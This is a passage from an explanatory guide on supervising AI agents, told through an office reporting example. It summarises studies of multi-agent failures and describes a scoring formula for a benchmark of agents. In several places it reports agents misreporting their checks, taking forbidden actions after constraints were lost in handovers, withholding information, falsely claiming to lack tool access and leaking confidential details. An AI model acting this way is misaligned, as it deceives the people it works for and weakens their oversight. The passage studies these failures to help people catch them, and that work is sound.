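6. **Ask for the evidence behind each claimed check.** "They agree" should come with the regional totals and the ledger totals side by side. If the agent can't produce them, she should treat the comparison as not done.
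7. **Ask whether the report serves its purpose.** The unmatched refunds come to £6,200. If including or excluding them would change the board's view of Leeds, the report isn't ready, even if it meets every written requirement.

If Ruth has only five minutes, she should trace the Leeds figure and look at the record of actions, because those checks cover the faults she couldn't see by reading the report. If she finds an error and the agent corrects it, she needs to check the figure again and make sure nothing else has changed.

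This order follows from the kinds of failure described above. No experiment has compared it with another way of checking.

### A score that counts the user's messages

Ruth also wants to know which agent will need the least correcting. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compares agents by replaying recorded sessions with a simulated user. A model infers from the recording what the original user wanted, what they would accept, and what led them to make each request. The simulated user then replies to whatever the new agent does. Resending the original messages wouldn't work, because "don't commit that yet" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

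The score multiplies success by a measure of how much steering the agent needed:

score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Here, s is the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, n_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent. Adding 1 counts the opening request and avoids dividing by zero. Suppose the real user sent five messages after the opening request.

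| Agent | Goals met | Further messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5 | 80 × 6/6 = 80 |
| B | 80% | 2 | 80 × 6/3 = 160 |
| C | 100% | 9 | 100 × 6/10 = 60 |

Agent B did as much as A with less help, so it deserves a higher score. But C comes last even though it did everything, and Ruth might well prefer it if an incomplete report were useless to her. The score also gives a one-word answer the same weight as a long complaint, which makes clarifying questions look burdensome. If A asked one more question and Ruth answered it, A would have to meet 93% of the goals to keep its score of 80, unless the answer saved her a later message.

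To test the simulated user, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one instructed to repeat actions the real user had objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. The second version scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23, so the simulated user responds to the difference, though far from perfectly. In about half of the replays, the simulated user also asked for work the real user had never requested.

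They then ran five models in the same harness on 58 tasks. The last four columns rank the models within groups of tasks. A detailed opening request states more than two criteria for the result. The user makes a situational request only if something happens during the task, such as a failed test.

| Model | Score | Detailed opening | Brief opening | No situational requests | Situational requests |
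|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 4th | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 1st | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 2nd | 4th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 5th | 5th | 5th | 5th |

The best model depended on how people stated and developed what they wanted. After a detailed opening, all the models met similar numbers of goals, but the GPT models needed fewer messages. The Claude models met more goals when the opening was brief. Each group contains only 23 to 35 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so a rerun could easily change some of these rankings. The two Claude models met 65.3% and 65.1% of the goals, so the overall gap between them comes almost entirely from the number of messages.

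Sixteen people who use coding agents then each replayed parts of their own sessions with three agents, without knowing which was which. Fourteen ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for the work in that session. Ruth could run a rough version of this test by having two agents write last quarter's report from her usual brief, comparing the results with the version she has already checked, and counting how many messages each agent needed from her.

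## When several people and agents share the work

So far, Ruth has dealt with one agent at a time. On a larger job, that agent may act as a *lead agent* and split the work among *subagents*, other agents with their own context windows. The lead agent then doesn't have to read every file the subagents read, but it receives only the findings they report.

### One report, six handovers

Suppose Ruth gives a lead agent her full brief for the quarterly report, and the agent uses one subagent for the figures and another for the writing.

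| Handover | What the message contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth to lead agent | The full brief | Priya looks after the Leeds refunds |
| Lead agent to figures subagent | "Total Q3 sales by region from Q3-final, less returns" | The board is deciding whether to close Leeds |
| Figures subagent to lead agent | A total for each region | Two Leeds refunds have no matching sale |
| Lead agent to writing subagent | The totals, the readers and the two-page limit | Ruth doesn't want a forecast yet |
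| Writing subagent to lead agent | A finished draft | The last paragraph is a forecast |
| Lead agent to Ruth | The report, with a note that the totals are correct | The lead agent checked only the addition |

Each message would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the others. The most serious omission is the pair of refunds, because the figures subagent noticed them. It could ask whether to count them, but its question, like any formal request for input, would go to the lead agent. If the lead agent replies "Leave them in", Ruth never learns that the subagent asked.

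The subagent may not ask about the doubt at all, because it doesn't know that £6,200 could affect the board's decision and so can't judge how much a wrong guess would matter. The lead agent knows about the decision but doesn't know about the doubt.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes a real case in which a lead agent told a subagent to look up a country's economic growth on the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors stopped the subagent from opening the page. The lead agent may not learn of a failure like this unless the subagent reports it. Telling subagents to report such failures led to only limited gains, perhaps because the lead agent also has to use the report.

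### Five handovers at 95%

If each handover keeps 95% of the constraints in a brief, about 77% (0.95⁵) remain after the first five handovers in the table. A brief with ten constraints would lose about two on average, and the chance that all ten survive is about 8%.

This assumes that every constraint is equally likely to be lost at every handover, whatever happened before. Some constraints are probably more fragile than others. Suppose half of them always survive and the other half survive each handover 90% of the time. The average at the first handover is still 95%, and after five handovers about 80% remain, slightly more than the 77% above. But all the losses are among the fragile constraints, of which only 59% remain. If the fragile constraints are the limits on what the agents may do, Ruth would be better off with losses spread at random.

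A constraint can also weaken when one agent hands a task to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) compared handovers that passed on the exact state of a blocked task with handovers that reworded it. The exact versions preserved every block and led to no forbidden actions. When a reworded message left the problem for someone else to deal with, the block no longer came across as binding 76.7% of the time, and the next agent took a forbidden action 60.8% of the time.

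Several agents can also miss the same rule at once. If three subagents each had an independent 5% chance of missing a rule, all three would miss it about once in 8,000 jobs. If the lead agent leaves the rule out of its plan 5% of the time, all three miss it once in 20. Using several copies of one model may cause a similar problem. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates between agents and found that teams built on a single model communicated better than mixed teams but recovered less well from mistakes. They suggest such teams may share blind spots. That would make a second copy of the same model a weaker check than it appears.

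A simple way to interrupt the decline is to give every agent Ruth's original rules as well. Each rule then goes through only one handover, so about 95% reach each agent however long the chain is. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reviews several studies that support this approach. In one, referring each agent back to the original request reduced unauthorised actions. In another, sending constraints through a separate channel restored those that compaction had dropped.

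### Passing on authority and responsibility

Giving every agent the whole brief can also reveal confidential information. If one subagent belongs to an outside translation firm, Ruth may not want to tell it that the Leeds office could close. Somebody has to decide what information each agent should get, what it may do and who answers for its mistakes.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework for these decisions in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. Their framework covers delegation from people to agents, between agents, and from agents to people.

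To match a task to an agent, the delegator considers eleven characteristics of the task, including how easy its result is to check, whether its effects are reversible, and how much private background it requires. Under a principle called *contract-first decomposition*, the delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. Otherwise it splits the task further, until each piece matches an available check. In a large network, agents and people would bid for tasks, and a contract would specify the checks and progress reports in advance. Small, routine tasks would not go through this process, since the negotiation could take more effort than the work is worth.

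Authority should shrink with each handover. For example, Ruth lets the lead agent read everything in the finance folder except payroll. The lead agent then lets the figures subagent read only "Q3-final" and gives the writing subagent no access to the folder. If a malicious web page takes control of the writing subagent, that subagent still can't read the accounts.

An agent remains fully responsible for work it delegates. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, then B must check C's work and answer to A for it, including any faults in it. When B delivers the result, A checks B's own work and the signed record showing that B verified C's.

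Ruth can't inspect every agent in a long chain, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points fixed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask her to renew its authority. They also worry about the *zone of indifference*, organisational researchers' term for the instructions people carry out without thinking. If every agent complies with any request that breaks no rule, a small misreading can pass down the whole chain. Agents should therefore question requests that are permissible but ambiguous, though to avoid approval fatigue they should interrupt people mainly when uncertainty or the stakes are high.

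Tomašev and colleagues have proposed the framework but haven't tested it. *AESP* (2026), which designs a payment protocol partly around the framework, calls it conceptual and notes that it leaves implementation open. Contract-first decomposition also seems hard to apply to work like Ruth's. Anyone can check a regional total, but the report can still mislead the board even if all ten totals are correct. Tomašev and colleagues accept that subjective tasks need a person to supply the values and respond to drafts. Liability can motivate a company that stands to lose money, but a subagent inside Ruth's own software has nothing to lose unless someone requires it to post a deposit, as the framework suggests for agents in open markets.

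### What goes wrong between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, a widely used list of 14 ways that teams of agents fail, based on an analysis of seven systems on more than 200 tasks. In one case, a supervising agent needed information from an agent that managed a phone, but the phone agent didn't pass it on and the supervisor didn't ask for it.

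The seven systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time, according to the summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Repeating steps was the most common problem, at 15.7%. Failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8% of the problems, and withholding information for 0.85%. The last figure may be low partly because withholding is hard to see in a log, since the reader has to know what the agent knew.

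*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the MAST definitions to three small models and found that agents withheld information in 18.5% of conversations. This much higher figure doesn't show an increase since 2025, because it is a share of conversations rather than problems, and the tasks and models are different. After training, agents went ahead without clarification less often but withheld information about as often as before (18.7%), so learning to ask for information doesn't necessarily teach an agent to share it.

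The best evidence on stronger models comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations on tasks such as legal work and contract negotiations, and each had private files that the others couldn't open.

Whether an agent contacted the others depended mostly on the wording of its instructions. It usually did so when the instructions named documents that another agent held, but otherwise it often worked alone, even with a directory of the other agents available. In an antitrust case, one agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" although another agent, which it had never contacted, had it. Lead agents submitted their work before replies arrived, especially in larger teams. Some delegated subtasks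 omitted or changed a price ceiling or an approval requirement.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some redid calculations. One agent reported that it had no web access, when it could have used a different tool. A false report like this can spread until the whole team stops trying to get access.

These problems were often not visible in the final result. In a dispute over poor service, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome, even though the supplier's agent had told the customer the confidential cause of the fault.

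Shekkizhar and colleagues set out to identify kinds of failure and don't estimate how common each is in everyday use. Their agents had no shared folder, so a team inside one company might find missing documents more easily. Easier access wouldn't help an agent that hands over work too early. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test based on office work, one agent created a file and passed the job on without fetching the material that belonged in it.

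Adding agents may not help much. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, which used open models weaker than today's best, going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Larger groups were also more likely to suppress a correct answer that only a minority supported. Access to sources helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required several facts.

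*AgentAsk* (2025) proposes a separate component that asks clarifying questions at each handover. Ruth can try simply telling the lead agent to forward every unresolved question in the subagent's own words. Given the limited gains in *Lost in Delegation*, she should still trace the Leeds total back to "Q3-final" herself.

### When the partner is an agent

Agents also change how people work with each other. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral tested this with 2,234 people in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, last revised October 2026). Each person worked for 40 minutes with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o to create adverts for a think tank's report. Partners shared a chat and a workspace where both could edit the text and choose pictures. Participants didn't know in advance which kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those with an agent realised it was one.

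People paired with an agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs. The agent did 58% of the text editing, compared with 50% for a partner in a human pair. The people's messages to the agent contained more instructions and planning and less of the friendly talk that builds rapport. They seem to have told the agent what to change instead of changing it themselves.

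People working with an agent also produced 50% more adverts each than people in human pairs, but fewer per team. If each member of a human pair makes four adverts, the pair makes eight, while one person with an agent makes six. Raters preferred the text from human–AI teams and the pictures from human pairs. The human–AI teams' texts were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, the two groups' adverts performed about equally well overall.

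Friendly conversation was correlated with higher output in human pairs but lower quality in human–AI teams. People who chat more may differ in other ways, so the conversation may not have caused either result. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added. It also used GPT-4o, which is now obsolete. The participants were strangers who worked together for 40 minutes, so they had little shared knowledge to lose.

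### Questions that colleagues no longer hear

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many questions that people used to ask colleagues now went to Claude first. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. About half of those interviewed said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed, while others said they dealt with colleagues less.

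Staff disagreed about whether this was a loss. Some were glad not to take up a colleague's time, and one still took the most important fifth of their questions to the team. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. These are impressions from employees of the company that makes Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. The shift may extend beyond that company. Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* mentions earlier reports of young workers asking chatbots, instead of managers or peers, about benefits and careers.

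Suppose Daniel wants to know why last quarter's Leeds refunds arrived late. If he asks an agent, it answers from the files in seconds and Priya can carry on working. If he asks Priya, it takes five minutes of her time, but she may mention that the warehouse is about to change its system. She also learns that he is working on Leeds, so they have common ground for the next task, which asking an agent may not give them.

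The team can also end up with conflicting information. Ruth's agent may have a note to subtract returns, while Daniel's follows an older report that left them in. If Ruth and Daniel never discuss it, two sets of totals could reach the board. A shared record of decisions and who made each one would prevent this with less effort than going back to asking colleagues about everything.

Mentoring is harder to replace. Tomašev and colleagues note that junior staff learn from narrow, repetitive tasks, which agents are also likely to take over first. They suggest deliberately giving people some of these tasks, chosen to be slightly beyond each person's current ability. That would slow the work in the short term, and nobody has yet measured how much skill it would preserve. But somebody has to be able to tell when an agent's work is wrong, and several Anthropic engineers worried about losing that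 ability.

The faster answer is probably worth having when the fact is already written down. Daniel should still ask Priya about the reasons for a decision, or anything the files don't explain. If he is new to the work, he could also calculate the Leeds total himself before looking at the agent's figure, then discuss any difference with her.
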